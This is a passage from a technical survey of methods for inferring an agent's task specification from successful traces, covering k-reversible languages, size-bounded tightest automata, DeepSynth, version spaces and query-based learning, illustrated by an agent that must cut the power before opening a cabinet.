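The result is the *least* k-reversible language that contains the sample, so every other k-reversible language that contains the sample also contains this one. It exists and is unique for every sample and every $k$, so the learner has no ties to break, and the order in which the successes arrive doesn't matter. The smallest-machine rule often leaves ties, and limiting the number of states doesn't guarantee a least language. Once b has failed, for example, one of the two smallest machines that fit accepts ba and the other accepts bb, so neither language contains the other.

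If the true task is k-reversible for the chosen $k$, it is one of the candidates. Because the most specific candidate is unique, the learner's language then lies inside the true task at every stage, so the learner never makes a false acceptance, however few successes it has seen. Each k-reversible language also has a finite characteristic sample, so false rejections eventually stop.

The method is also much faster than an exact search for a smallest machine. Berwick and Pilato give its running time as $O(kn^3)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For $k=0$, *On inferring zero-reversible languages* (Mäkinen, 2000) gives a linear-time method.

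### The cabinet again

The record contains the successes ab and aab. The prefix tree has the states Start, A, AB, AA and AAB, plus a rejecting state.

With $k=0$ every pair of states shares the empty leader. The algorithm first merges the two accepting states, AB and AAB. Event b now leads from both A and AA to the merged state, so A and AA merge, and the second a becomes a loop. Event a then leads to A from both Start and A, so condition 3 applies again and Start merges with A. The final machine accepts any number of a, including none, followed by b, so it would let the agent open the cabinet with the power on.

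With $k=1$, the first two merges are allowed because AB and AAB both follow a b, and A and AA both follow an a. The third merge is not allowed because no event comes before Start, so Start has no leader of length one. The resulting machine accepts one or more a's followed by a b, which is the true task.

With $k=2$ only the accepting states merge, since both follow the pair ab. State AA follows the pair aa, but only one event comes before A, so A and AA stay separate. The machine accepts only ab and aab.

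| k | Sequences accepted | b alone | aaab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number of a, then b | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
| 1 | one or more a, then b | rejects | accepts |
| 2 | ab and aab | rejects | rejects, wrongly |

After one more success, aaab, the learner with $k=2$ merges the states for aa and aaa and learns the true task. But the learner with $k=0$ will keep allowing b alone for as long as it sees only successes.

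The result therefore depends on $k$, which successes cannot determine. For a fixed $k$, Gold's theorem does not apply, because the class of k-reversible languages leaves out some finite languages. For example, the language that contains only ab and aab is not 1-reversible, so a learner with $k=1$ has to add strings to it. But every finite language is k-reversible for a large enough $k$. If the learner could consider all values of $k$ at once, its class would contain all finite languages and some infinite ones, and Gold's theorem would rule out learning from successes alone.

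A few recorded failures can help choose $k$. Angluin's method starts with $k=0$ and raises $k$ until the machine accepts none of them. In the example, a single failure on b is enough because it rules out $k=0$, and $k=1$ gives the true task. The smallest-machine rule still had 216 candidates after four failures. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious learner, since the true task happens to be 1-reversible. The failure on b also requires someone to open the live cabinet once, or to tell the learner that b is not allowed.

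### What the learner infers about order

A different task shows when a learner of this kind accepts an untried order. Let a and b now stand for picking up each of two parcels, o for delivering them to the office and p for delivering them to the post room. The agent has succeeded with abo, bao and abp.

With $k=0$ the learner adds one trace, bap. The beginnings ab and ba share the continuation o, so the learner treats them as interchangeable and lets p follow ba because it has followed ab. This inference is useful if the order of picking up the parcels doesn't matter. But if the post room accepts only parcels stacked with b on top, the learner is wrong to accept bap, and the true task was not 0-reversible. With $k=1$ the learner adds nothing, because ab and ba end in different events. If the agent closed its bag (x) after picking up the parcels, both beginnings would end in x, and the learner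 would infer baxp from the successes abxo, baxo and abxp.

The learner never infers bao from abo alone, whatever the value of $k$, because a single trace without repeated events gives the algorithm nothing to merge. More generally, the learner must see both orders of two events succeed with the same continuation before it carries other continuations over from one order to the other. It does not swap events just because they look independent.

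This can leave the learner with very little to infer. Suppose the agent may pick up three parcels in any order before going to the office. The task is 0-reversible, but the learner still has to see all six orders. Only one of them, cbao, includes picking up b while holding only c. If that trace is missing from the record, the learner can't infer the step from the other successes. This protects it well against dangerous orders, but it also rejects harmless ones until someone has tried them.

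### English auxiliary verbs

Berwick and Pilato tested Angluin's algorithm on English auxiliary verbs, which follow strict rules of order. Their corpus was 92 versions of one statement, from "Judy gives bread" to "Judy would have been being given bread". It covered the combinations of tense, aspect and voice, with nine modal verbs such as "could" and "must", but left out negatives and questions.

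With $k=0$ the learner produced loops and accepted infinitely many wrong sentences. The corpus contains "Judy is given bread" and "Judy is being given bread", so "Judy is" and "Judy is being" share the continuation "given bread". With $k=0$, one shared continuation is enough for the learner to give both beginnings all the same continuations, so it also accepts "Judy is being being given bread". With $k=1$ this does not happen, because the two beginnings end in different words, and the learner reproduced the corpus without errors.

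With $k=1$, a suitable set of 48 sentences from the corpus was enough for the learner to infer the other 44, including some of the longest and rarest. A larger $k$ makes the learner more cautious about generalising. With $k=2$ it needed 76 sentences, and with $k=3$ or more it needed all 92, so it did not generalise at all.

For the second, harder test, Berwick and Pilato compiled 735 sequences of words that can come before a noun, such as "these very oldest two hundred very big deer".

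| Value of k | States in the inferred machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | accepts far too much; "a", "all", "no" and "these" become interchangeable |
| 1 | 33 | still accepts wrong phrases, such as "a score of all deer" |
| 2 | 81 | matches the corpus; 359 of the 735 sequences are enough |

Whether "all" may follow "of" depends on the word before "of". The learner makes the mistake with $k=1$ because it compares only the last word, but it can take the earlier word into account with $k=2$. An agent has the same problem when an unrelated event comes between a precaution and the step that requires it.

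These experiments show that some real systems of ordering rules are k-reversible for a small $k$, and that half of the permitted sequences can then be enough to learn them. They are weaker evidence of what a learner would achieve without help. Berwick and Pilato chose $k$ by treating everything outside the corpus as wrong, which amounts to having a complete list of failures. They also worked backwards from the finished language to get the sets of 48 and 359 examples, which were the smallest that could suffice. A random selection of the same size would usually leave gaps. The noun-phrase corpus was also incomplete, and Berwick and Pilato suspected that many of the last 20 or so states were interchangeable and stayed separate only because examples were missing.

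Splitting the material helped in one case. After Berwick and Pilato set aside the forms with "do" and the rare ones with "be being", even $k=0$ worked for active and passive sentences separately, using 18 of 44 examples for the active and 14 of 22 for the passive. In the noun phrases, removing all constructions with "of" made the rest almost 1-reversible, but this did not help, because a few exceptions are enough to trigger merges that spread through the machine.

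### Tasks outside the class

The guarantee against false acceptances holds only if the true task is k-reversible for the chosen $k$, and there is no reason to expect this of most tasks. A slight change to the cabinet example produces a task that is not k-reversible for any $k$. Let event w be "walk across the room". The agent may walk across the room and cut the power any number of times, in any order, but it must cut the power at least once before it opens the cabinet.

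Suppose a learner with $k=1$ sees three successes:

- wab: the agent walks, cuts the power and opens the cabinet.
- awab: it cuts the power, walks, cuts the power again and opens the cabinet.
- awb: it cuts the power, walks and opens the cabinet.

The beginnings w and aw both end in w, and both lead to success if the agent continues with ab, so the learner treats them as having the same continuations. Since b can follow aw, the machine also accepts wb, in which the agent walks to the cabinet and opens it with the power on. All three successes were correct, and the learner added only what its class required. Even the most specific machine in a class can permit the order that a cautious designer wanted to rule out.

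Raising $k$ only moves the mistake to longer strings. With $k=2$ the learner rejects wb, but it accepts wwb after seeing successes in which the agent walks twice in a row. For any $k$, once the agent has walked $k$ times in a row, the last $k$ events are the same whether or not it has cut the power. The definition uses only those events, but the task depends on something that may have happened arbitrarily long ago.

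As successes accumulate, such a learner's guess still grows to a well-defined limit, the least k-reversible language that contains the whole task. It then makes no more false rejections, but it keeps the false acceptances that are unavoidable in this class. In the example with $k=1$, it ends up accepting any sequence of one or more walks and cuts followed by b. The only traces it wrongly accepts are those in which the agent walks at least once and never cuts the power, all of which are dangerous.

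Head, Kobayashi and Yokomori (1998), in *Locality, Reversibility, and Beyond*, discuss such approximations of an arbitrary regular language by members of an infinite series of classes. The reversible languages are the second class in the series, and every class in it can be learned from successes. The paper also gives a uniform procedure for deciding whether a given regular language belongs to a given class. A designer who already has a rough automaton for the task could use this procedure to check whether a class is suitable before learning starts.

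Other researchers have looked for different or wider classes. In *Learning Reversible Languages with Terminal Distinguishability*, Sempere (2006) adds another criterion for merging and obtains a related hierarchy, again with a smallest language for every sample and a running time cubic in the sample size. In a 0-reversible language, the continuations of two beginnings are either identical or have nothing in common. Latteux and colleagues relax this by allowing certain nondeterministic automata, in which an event may lead to several states. The full class is too large to learn from successes, but they found two learnable parts, one of them learnable in polynomial time. Gold's theorem limits how far this can go, because every learnable class that contains an infinite language must leave out some finite ones.

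Sometimes it is easier to change the events than the class. If the labelling function did not record walking, the altered task would become the original task again, which is 1-reversible. The labelling function could also record a only when the power goes off, so that a second pull of the switch leaves no event. Then an agent that has not yet cut the power still needs an a, while one that has cut it can never produce another. The two situations have no continuation in common, so the task becomes 0-reversible, however much the agent walks. Both changes require a designer who already knows which events matter to the task.

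## A compromise: the tightest machine within a size limit

A designer who cannot tell whether a task is k-reversible can limit the number of states instead. Avellaneda and Petrenko, in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019), proposed this for learning from successes alone. Their learner receives the recorded successes $P$ and a whole number $n$. A candidate is any automaton that accepts all of $P$ and has at most $n$ states. The learner has to find a candidate $A$ such that no other candidate $A'$ satisfies

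$$L(A') \subsetneq L(A),$$

where $L(A)$ is the language of $A$. In other words, no other candidate permits only a part of what $A$ permits. Such a candidate is a *tightest* machine for the limit $n$.

The size limit is meant to rule out the prefix tree, and the tightness requirement is meant to rule out the machine that accepts everything. Under both constraints, the learner uses a limited number of states to exclude as much as it can.

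The size limit also gets around Gold's theorem. Suppose some automaton with at most $n$ states accepts exactly the true task $L$. For a fixed set of events, only finitely many automata have at most $n$ states. One success is enough to eliminate a candidate that rejects it, so a finite set of successes can eliminate every candidate that rejects part of $L$. Every remaining candidate accepts all of $L$, so $L$ is the only tightest language left.

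This guarantee fails if the task needs more than $n$ states. Every candidate that accepts the whole task then accepts something else too, and no success can reveal the mistake. The guarantee also covers only the final guess. Before that, a learner with a size limit may wrongly accept some traces, an error that using the right k-reversible class prevents. Roy and colleagues point out that several tightest machines can fit the same record, because two languages can overlap without either containing the other. Their method returns one of these machines, which may permit traces that the true task forbids.

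### Shrinking the language step by step

Avellaneda and Petrenko search for a tightest machine by generating artificial failures, which are traces that rule out candidates and that nobody has observed. Roy and colleagues found that many steps of this search produce a machine that is no tighter than the previous one. Their own algorithm makes the language smaller at every step:

1. Start with the one-state machine that accepts everything.
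2. Write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some candidate's language lies strictly inside the current machine's language.
3. Give the formula to a SAT solver. If the solver finds a solution, read the new machine off it and go back to step 2.
4. If there is no solution, return the current machine.

The formula compares two languages that may both be infinite by tracking both machines as they read the same trace. Whenever a trace can bring the current machine to a rejecting state, the new machine must also be in a rejecting state, which keeps the new language inside the old one. To make the new language strictly smaller, the formula also requires a trace of at most $n^2$ events that the current machine accepts and the new one rejects. This length is enough because the two machines have at most $n^2$ pairs of states. The algorithm eventually stops because the language shrinks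 each time and the number of candidates is finite.

Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states. They drew 1,000 successes of up to ten events from each automaton, and capped $n$ at 10 and each run at 1,000 seconds. On average, their algorithm took 14% as many steps as the older one but 9% more time. These figures do not show how closely the learned machines matched the original automata.

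Another experiment by Roy and colleagues gives some indication of accuracy, although it used formulas in linear temporal logic instead of automata. This logic describes sequences with operators such as "always" and "until". The researchers generated 10,000 successes, each ten events long, from each of 12 common patterns and looked for a tight formula of size 10 or less. In 5 of the 12 cases, the formula from their new method permitted nothing that the true pattern forbids. An alternative method that relied entirely on artificial failures achieved this in 3. All the other formulas would produce false acceptances, even after 10,000 successes.

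This result probably makes the approach look worse than it is. To save time, the new method compared formulas only on traces of up to eight events, so it could miss a tighter formula. At least one of the true patterns, as written, also exceeds the size limit. But a designer with a real task could run into both problems without noticing, because the successes alone would not reveal them.

The same paper applies the method to simulated drone flights. According to one learned formula, a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This may be a rule the drone has to follow or just a pattern in the recorded flights, and more flights of the same kind would not settle which.

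### Counting accepted traces

Bordais and Neider count the traces of at most $2n-2$ events that each candidate accepts, and they look for the candidate with the lowest count. This count replaces the comparison of languages.

This candidate is always a tightest machine. The proof uses the standard fact that two automata with at most $n$ states and different languages disagree on some trace of at most $2n-2$ events. Suppose the candidate $A$ has the lowest count, but another candidate $A'$ accepts only a part of $L(A)$. Then $A'$ rejects some short trace that $A$ accepts and accepts no short trace that $A$ rejects, so its count is lower. This contradicts the choice of $A$.

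A program can find the count without listing the traces. Let $N(q,m)$ be the number of traces of length $m$ that end in state $q$, and let $e(q',q)$ be the number of events that lead from $q'$ to $q$. Then

$$N(q,m+1)=\sum_{q'} N(q',m)\,e(q',q),$$

and adding up the values for all accepting states and all lengths up to $2n-2$ gives the count.

Finding the best candidate is harder. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether some candidate accepts at most a given number of these traces is NP-complete. They describe this as the first complexity result directly about learning automata from successes alone. The result also suggests a binary search over the count, which is better in theory because it needs only polynomially many solver calls in $n$ and the number of events, while the best known bound for the step-by-step algorithm is exponential in $n$.

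In practice the advantage disappeared. Bordais and Neider wrote the search as an integer program, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints, and ran it on the same 28 samples. It was much slower than the algorithm of Roy and colleagues, which never took many more than 20 steps. Counting was more useful for choosing where to start. A random search changed one transition at a time to find a machine with a low count, and the step-by-step algorithm then started from that machine instead of the one that accepts everything. Of the ten samples that had taken the original algorithm at least 500 seconds, the combination was clearly faster on three. Leaving out the time for the random search, the new starting point saved a lot of time on five samples but made one slower.

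### The cabinet under different size limits

In the cabinet example, the result depends heavily on $n$. Again, the record contains only the successes ab and aab, and the true task is one or more a followed by a single b. With $n=2$, four candidates are tightest.

| What the machine accepts | Accepted traces of at most two events | b alone |
|---|---|---|
| traces that end in an odd run of b | b, ab | accepts, wrongly |
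| traces with an odd number of b | b, ab, ba | accepts, wrongly |
| traces that return to the initial state, which any event leaves and the next b re-enters | empty trace, ab, bb | rejects |
| traces with at least one a | a, aa, ab, ba | rejects |

None of these languages contains another, so inclusion gives no reason to prefer one. The step-by-step algorithm returns whichever it reaches first. If the solver first finds the machine for "at least one a", the algorithm stops there, because no other candidate lies inside it. If the solver first finds the machine for "ends in b", the algorithm goes on to the odd run of b. Whether the agent may open the cabinet straight away therefore depends on the solver's search order.

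Counting accepted traces breaks the tie. With $n=2$, the count covers traces of at most two events, and the machine for an odd run of b accepts only two of them. This machine starts in a rejecting state. Event b switches between its two states, and event a always leads to the initial state. The machine accepts every trace that the true task allows, but it also accepts b alone, so the tightest machine by this measure lets the agent open the cabinet with the power on. More successes cannot correct this, because all four machines already accept every trace of the true task.

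Raising the limit changes the result as follows.

| n | Machine with the lowest count | b alone | aaab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
| 2 | traces that end in an odd run of b | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
| 3 | any number of a, then b | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
| 4 | one or more a, then b (true task) | rejects | accepts |
| 5 or more | ab and aab | rejects | rejects, wrongly |

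The row for $n=3$ shows a weakness of counting accepted traces. Another tightest machine with three states accepts the whole task repeated any number of times, including none. It rejects every trace that begins with b, but it accepts five traces of at most four events (the empty trace, ab, aab, aaab and abab), while the machine for "any number of a, then b" accepts only four. Because the count gives every trace the same weight, it ranks the machine that allows opening the live cabinet above one that only allows extra repetitions.

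Even with the correct size limit, inclusion is not enough to identify the right machine. With $n=4$, one of the tightest machines accepts any chain of the blocks ab and aab, so it wrongly accepts abab and wrongly rejects aaab. More successes help here, since observing aaab eliminates this machine.

If $n$ is below four, no machine within the limit can represent the task, and some false acceptances are permanent. The learner needs more data if $n$ is above four. With $n=5$, counting gives the true task once aaab is recorded as a success. With $n=6$, it also needs aaaab, and each further state requires one more success. A designer who fears false acceptances more than delay therefore has a reason to set $n$ too high rather than too low.

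### DeepSynth and the ban on unseen sequences

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) mixes the two rules differently. Its method looks for the smallest machine but bans event sequences of a chosen length $l$ that never occurred in the record. The search starts with one state. When the solver finds a machine that fits the record, the program checks every sequence of $l$ events that could occur anywhere in it. If one is missing from the record, the program bans it and searches again. It adds a state only when no machine of the current size satisfies all the bans.

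DeepSynth also uses a different kind of trace. Its "positive" traces record what the agent has managed to do in the environment, whether or not it earned a reward. If the agent had once opened the live cabinet and nothing had happened, b would be a positive trace, and the machine would have to allow it. The agent then has to learn from the rewards which of the possible orders are worth following.

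If the record contains only ab and aab, the method gives these results for the cabinet:

- With $l=1$, the one-state machine passes the check, because both events have occurred.
- With $l=2$, the program bans ba and bb. The smallest machine then has a loop for a in its initial state and a b that leads to a final state, so it accepts any number of a followed by b. It allows b alone, since a ban on pairs does not restrict which event comes first.
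- With $l=3$, the program also bans aaa, which removes the loop. The machine accepts only ab and aab.

Adding one more success, aaab, makes the last result worse. The sequence aaa has now occurred, so the loop returns and the smallest machine for $l=3$ again accepts b alone. The machine for the true task also satisfies the bans, but the method selects the smaller one. Adding an artificial "start" event to the beginning of every trace avoids this, because "start" followed by b is then an unseen pair, and the method finds the true task with $l=2$.

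Hasanbeig and colleagues tested DeepSynth on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards. The character must climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key, which earns 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. The agent's only input is the screen, and an event occurs whenever the character touches an object. Each state of the learned machine has its own neural network, and the agent receives a small bonus for touching an object for the first time in an episode.

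The agent found the key, opened a door and discovered a shortcut that skips the middle ladder. A hierarchical learner called h-DQN took 2 million steps to open a door, and two others took 100 million and 200 million. The standard deep learner DQN made no progress, and neither did methods that learn reward machines, including the one by Xu and colleagues. These results are from 2021, and the methods in the comparison are older.

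The game gives little evidence about the ban. DeepSynth without the bonus made no progress either, so the machine alone was not enough, and the comparison did not include a version without the ban. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same method by Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, changes the bonus so that the agent earns it for reaching a new state of the machine. They argue that needless routes in the machine do no harm, because the agent abandons them as the real reward spreads back through the networks. This is reasonable in a game, where the character loses a life after a bad attempt and the agent can start again.

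The ban's effect on a machine's size is clearer in their other experiments, where the learned machine had as many states as the true one in 17 of 23 tasks and more in the other six. For bringing wood to a craft table, the true machine has three states, while the learned one has six and includes transitions for other materials such as grass and iron. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that the learner treats every event observed before a reward as necessary for that reward.

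They also tried MINT, a tool that merges the states of a prefix tree. Depending on its settings, MINT produced machines that were too large or too permissive, and the most permissive had only one state. For one crafting task, its best machine had 49 states, while DeepSynth's had six.

### Setting n and l

In these methods, the choice of $n$ or $l$ largely determines whether the agent may try a new order, but the papers offer little guidance on choosing it. Avellaneda and Petrenko write in their abstract that the maximum number of states "determines the degree of approximation". Roy and colleagues ask for a "suitable bound" that prevents overfitting and keeps the machine readable, and Bordais and Neider assume that $n is "small enough" to exclude the machine that accepts only the record. These are all warnings against setting the limit too high, but in the cabinet example the dangerous mistakes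 come from setting it too low.

The experiments don't fill the gap, because the researchers knew roughly how large the true automata were. They generated the 28 samples from automata with at most ten states and tried limits of up to ten or eight. The programs of Roy and colleagues start with one state and work upwards, but only to save time, and they continue to the user's limit. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of methods for learning temporal-logic formulas, also treats the size bound as part of the input. Only two of the twelve entries in its comparison table learn from successes alone.

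Three papers set $l$ to 2, for different reasons. Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020) introduced the parameter in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* and chose 2 to balance the solver's workload against overgeneralisation. Hasanbeig and colleagues say 2 fit their setting best after some tuning. In the longer account, 2 is the tool's default. Hasanbeig and colleagues add that $l$ does not affect whether the machine is correct, by which they mean that it accepts the recorded traces. However, $l$ greatly affects whether the machine is correct about an untried order.

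A designer who knows the stages of a task can estimate how many states it needs and set $n$ somewhat higher. Failures can also guide the choice of $n$, as they do for $k$ in Angluin's method. Suppose b is a recorded failure, and the learner raises $n$ until the machine with the lowest count rejects b. The search goes through the first three rows of the table and stops at $n=4$ with the true task. But the result depends on which failure the learner has seen. If the only recorded failure is ba, the search stops at $n=2$ with the machine for an odd run of b, which rejects ba but still lets the agent open the cabinet first.

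## The case for not choosing yet

Each of the rules so far selects one machine, which either allows or forbids every untried order. In the cabinet example, one consistent machine allows b alone and another forbids it. An agent that keeps only one of them can't tell that the record fits the other equally well. It could instead keep every machine that fits the record, act where they all agree, and stop or ask someone where they disagree.

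### Version spaces

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave this idea its standard form in 1982. A *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in a stated class that are consistent with the examples so far. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) explains that a program does not have to list them all. If the class is ordered from specific to general, the program can store just the most specific and the most general consistent hypotheses, because everything between them is consistent too. A new success may make the specific boundary more general, and a new failure may make the general boundary more specific, until the two meet and a single hypothesis remains.

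For unrestricted automata, the boundaries are easy to find but useless for judging new traces. The lower boundary is the prefix tree, which accepts only the recorded successes, and the upper boundary accepts everything except the recorded failures. For any trace outside the record, some automaton within these boundaries accepts it and another rejects it. An agent that acted only when all the automata agreed on success could therefore only repeat its recorded successes.

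A limit on the number of states makes the set finite, but its boundaries can have many members. With two states and no failures, the lower boundary for the cabinet already consists of the four tightest machines from the previous section. The problem is worse with more expressive formalisms. VanLehn and Ball (1987), in *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-free Grammars*, warn that a hypothesis language can be so powerful that no program can compute some of the boundary updates.

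In *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994) use a narrower class, built from the recorded successes. In the simplest version, the candidates are the machines made by merging states of the prefix tree. A merge may leave several transitions for one event, in which case the machine accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For ab and aab, the tree has five states besides the rejecting one, which can be grouped in 52 ways.

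One recorded failure on b rules out 25 of the 52 merged machines. A merged machine can read b first only if Start has merged with A or AA, the two states with a transition on b, and any such machine also accepts the one-step trace b. The remaining 27 therefore reject every trace that begins with b. The four most general of these form what Dupont and colleagues call the border set. Three of them accept every trace that begins with a, and the fourth accepts the whole task repeated any number of times. The agent now knows that ab and aab succeed and that it must not start with the cabinet, but it doesn't know whether aaab or abab succeeds.

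This works because the true task is among the 52. In general, the true task is among the candidates only if the recorded successes together use every transition and accepting state of the true machine. *Incremental interactive algorithm for regular grammar inference* (1996) relaxes this condition by letting the learner question a teacher while the record is still incomplete.

### A pessimistic and an optimistic model

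Aineto and Scala apply version spaces to a different kind of model, for which the boundaries are much easier to work with. A planning program needs a model of when each action is possible and what it changes. They describe a situation as a list of yes-or-no facts and assume that an action's precondition is a list of facts that must all hold. The learner sees both successful and failed actions and observes every fact.

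The pessimistic precondition contains every fact that held each time the action worked. The optimistic one starts empty. After a failure, it has to include some fact from the pessimistic precondition that was missing at the time. If several facts qualify, the learner keeps each as an alternative. Opening the cabinet might give the following sequence.

| Attempt | Outcome | Pessimistic precondition | Optimistic precondition |
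|---|---|---|---|
| power off, gloves on, torch on | works | all three facts | none |
| power on, gloves off, torch on | fails | all three facts | power off, or gloves on |
| power off, gloves off, torch on | works | power off and torch on | power off |

After these three attempts, both models allow the agent to open the cabinet with the power off and the torch on, and both forbid it with the power on. They differ only when the power and the torch are both off.

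The learner treats the effects of actions in a similar way. If the true model belongs to the class and the record is correct, every step that the pessimistic model allows is possible in reality, and the optimistic model allows every step that is possible in reality. A plan from the pessimistic model therefore always works, and if the optimistic model yields no plan, no plan exists. The agent could carry out a plan from the pessimistic model if it finds one, and give up if it finds none even in the optimistic model. If it finds a plan only in the optimistic model, it could stop at the first step that the pessimistic model does not allow and ask about that step.

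Aineto and Scala tested the two models on four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and running a lift. They took the working examples from solutions to 20 random problems per domain and produced failures by trying random actions along the way. They used half of the examples for learning and half for testing. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of accepted steps that are possible with the share of possible steps that the model accepts. The optimistic model usually scored higher at first, and the pessimistic model overtook it as examples accumulated. The pessimistic model did better where most random actions failed, as in block stacking, and the optimistic model did better where failures were less common.

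F1 is a questionable measure here because it gives false acceptances and false rejections similar weight, although the pessimistic model is meant to avoid false acceptances even if that means more false rejections. The experiments also scored the models separately and did not include an agent that used both. Stern and Juba, who had earlier studied the pessimistic model alone, also bounded the number of examples it needs.

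The method works for the cabinet only if the agent can see whether the power is off. If the agent has to remember whether it pulled the switch, the candidates are automata again, and the set of candidates no longer has neat boundaries.

### Choosing the question

When candidates disagree about a trace, a correct answer about that trace eliminates at least one of them. A good question divides the candidates as evenly as possible, so that either answer eliminates many of them. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer eliminates at most half the candidates, so no strategy can guarantee to single out one of $N$ candidates with fewer than $\log_2 N$ questions.

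Take the 216 four-state machines that fit the cabinet record after four failures (b, the empty trace, a and bab). Singling out one of them takes at least eight questions in the worst case. The trace bb is a mediocre first question, since 60 machines accept it and 156 reject it. The trace baab splits them almost evenly, 117 to 99. Someone who knows the task can answer without anybody touching the cabinet:

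| Question | Answer | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| baab | not allowed | 99 |
| ba | not allowed | 60 |
| bbab | not allowed | 20 |

The 20 remaining machines are exactly those that reject every trace beginning with b. Three questions are enough to settle that the dangerous order is rejected, even though 19 of the 20 machines are wrong and they still differ on harmless traces such as aaab. An agent that keeps all 20 can stop asking here, but a learner that has to find the one correct machine must continue.

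Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a learner of this kind for temporal-logic formulas on finite traces. It generates every formula up to a size limit and keeps those that fit the traces labelled so far. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The learner takes a smallest remaining formula as its hypothesis and another remaining formula as a rival.
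2. It looks for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
3. Otherwise it asks the teacher whether the trace is acceptable and deletes every formula that gives the wrong answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
4. It stops when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis on any trace.

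Roy and Huang tried this on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. The learner found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. For tasks in which any trace was possible, it needed 16.2 labels on average, including ten for an initial random sample, and the number of labels grew with the size of the target. In four simulated environments, where it asked only about traces that an agent could produce, it needed 12.5 on average.

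| Size of target formula | Labels, on average | Time per run | Formulas generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 0.01 s | 200 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 0.1 s | 56,000 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 1.1 s | 536,000 |
| 7 | 20.9 | 7.9 s | 3.9 million |

The number of questions grows slowly, but the number of candidates grows quickly. Raising the size limit from eight to nine produced 31.4 million formulas in a single run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. A version that left the formulas implicit in a SAT problem used 0.6 GB but finished only two of eight such runs within ten minutes.

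Choosing questions for an even split made little difference, needing 15.7 labels against 16.2 when the learner compared the smallest formulas first. Stopping too early mattered much more. When the learner gave up after three rivals had yielded no question, it found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs without an environment, depending on the order of the rivals, and in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs with one. In the environments, 300 random tests per run exposed only 21 of 135 wrong results, because the remaining errors were in traces that random behaviour almost never produces but a purposeful agent may well produce.

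### Questions about an expert's behaviour

A learner can also query an expert's policy. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) return to their earlier setting, in which a learner observes an expert. This time the learner does not know which positions count as events, so it has to infer both the labelling and the reward machine.

Each question is whether the expert acts differently after two histories that end at the same position, since a difference again points to different machine states. To rate a question, the observer samples some of the candidates that fit so far and counts how many put the two histories in the same state and how many put them in different states. The smaller count is the question's score, so the best questions split the sample in half. If the expert acts differently, the observer eliminates every candidate that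 put the histories in the same state. Identical behavior eliminates none, because an expert may act the same way in different machine states.

For the task of patrolling four rooms, Shehab and colleagues started with all histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 candidates. They then lengthened the histories one step at a time and allowed 250 questions per step. By 13 steps, after at most 1,750 questions, only the true machine and its renamings remained in 96.6% of 30 trials. With the same budget but questions chosen at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

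Comparing all histories of up to nine steps also identified the machine, but it produced 414 million informative pairs, which took up 24.8 GB. The selected questions left 292,000 pairs, which took up 0.15 GB, and halved the time from about 7,190 to 3,540 seconds. These savings are large, but the observer can look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history, and 1,750 such questions would be a lot for a person to answer. Shehab and colleagues note that the observer could stop sooner if all remaining candidates led to the same behaviour, although their method does not yet check for this.

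### Labels, counterexamples and preferences

Angluin had already distinguished several kinds of such questions in 1988. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given trace belongs to the language, and in an *equivalence query*, it asks whether its whole hypothesis is correct. Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 uses both to learn automata, and receives a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. Equivalence queries are hard for a person to answer, since they would have to read an automaton and find its mistake, so Roy and Huang avoid them.

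Even labelling one trace may be difficult. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) cites evidence that people compare two examples more reliably than they judge one. Its learner can therefore also query which of two traces the teacher prefers. Assuming the teacher never prefers a forbidden trace to an allowed one, a preference for $y$ over $x$ rules out every candidate that accepts $x$ and rejects $y$.

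A comparison rules out fewer automata than a label does. Shah and colleagues varied the penalty for requesting a label relative to a comparison, in a task where a robot that had been in water had to dry off before recharging. Each time the penalty doubled, the learner requested one fewer label and roughly two more comparisons. It could manage with fewer than the 11 labels L* needed, but it asked more questions in total. The learner can also find answers that contradict each other, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, and drop them or return them to the teacher, but it can't detect an error that contradicts no other answer.

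### Acting under several specifications

An agent may have to act before anyone has answered its questions. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give each candidate formula $\varphi$ a probability $P(\varphi)$ of being the true task and compare four criteria for a good execution:

- *Most likely* considers only the most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage* satisfies as many formulas as possible, regardless of their probabilities.
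- *Minimum regret* maximises $\sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\,v(\varphi)$, where $v(\varphi)$ is 1 if the execution satisfies $\varphi$ and −1 if not.
- *Chance constrained* does the same but keeps only the most probable formulas, just enough of them to reach a total probability of at least $1-\delta$.

Each criterion combines the candidates into a single reward machine that tracks progress on all of them at once, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy.

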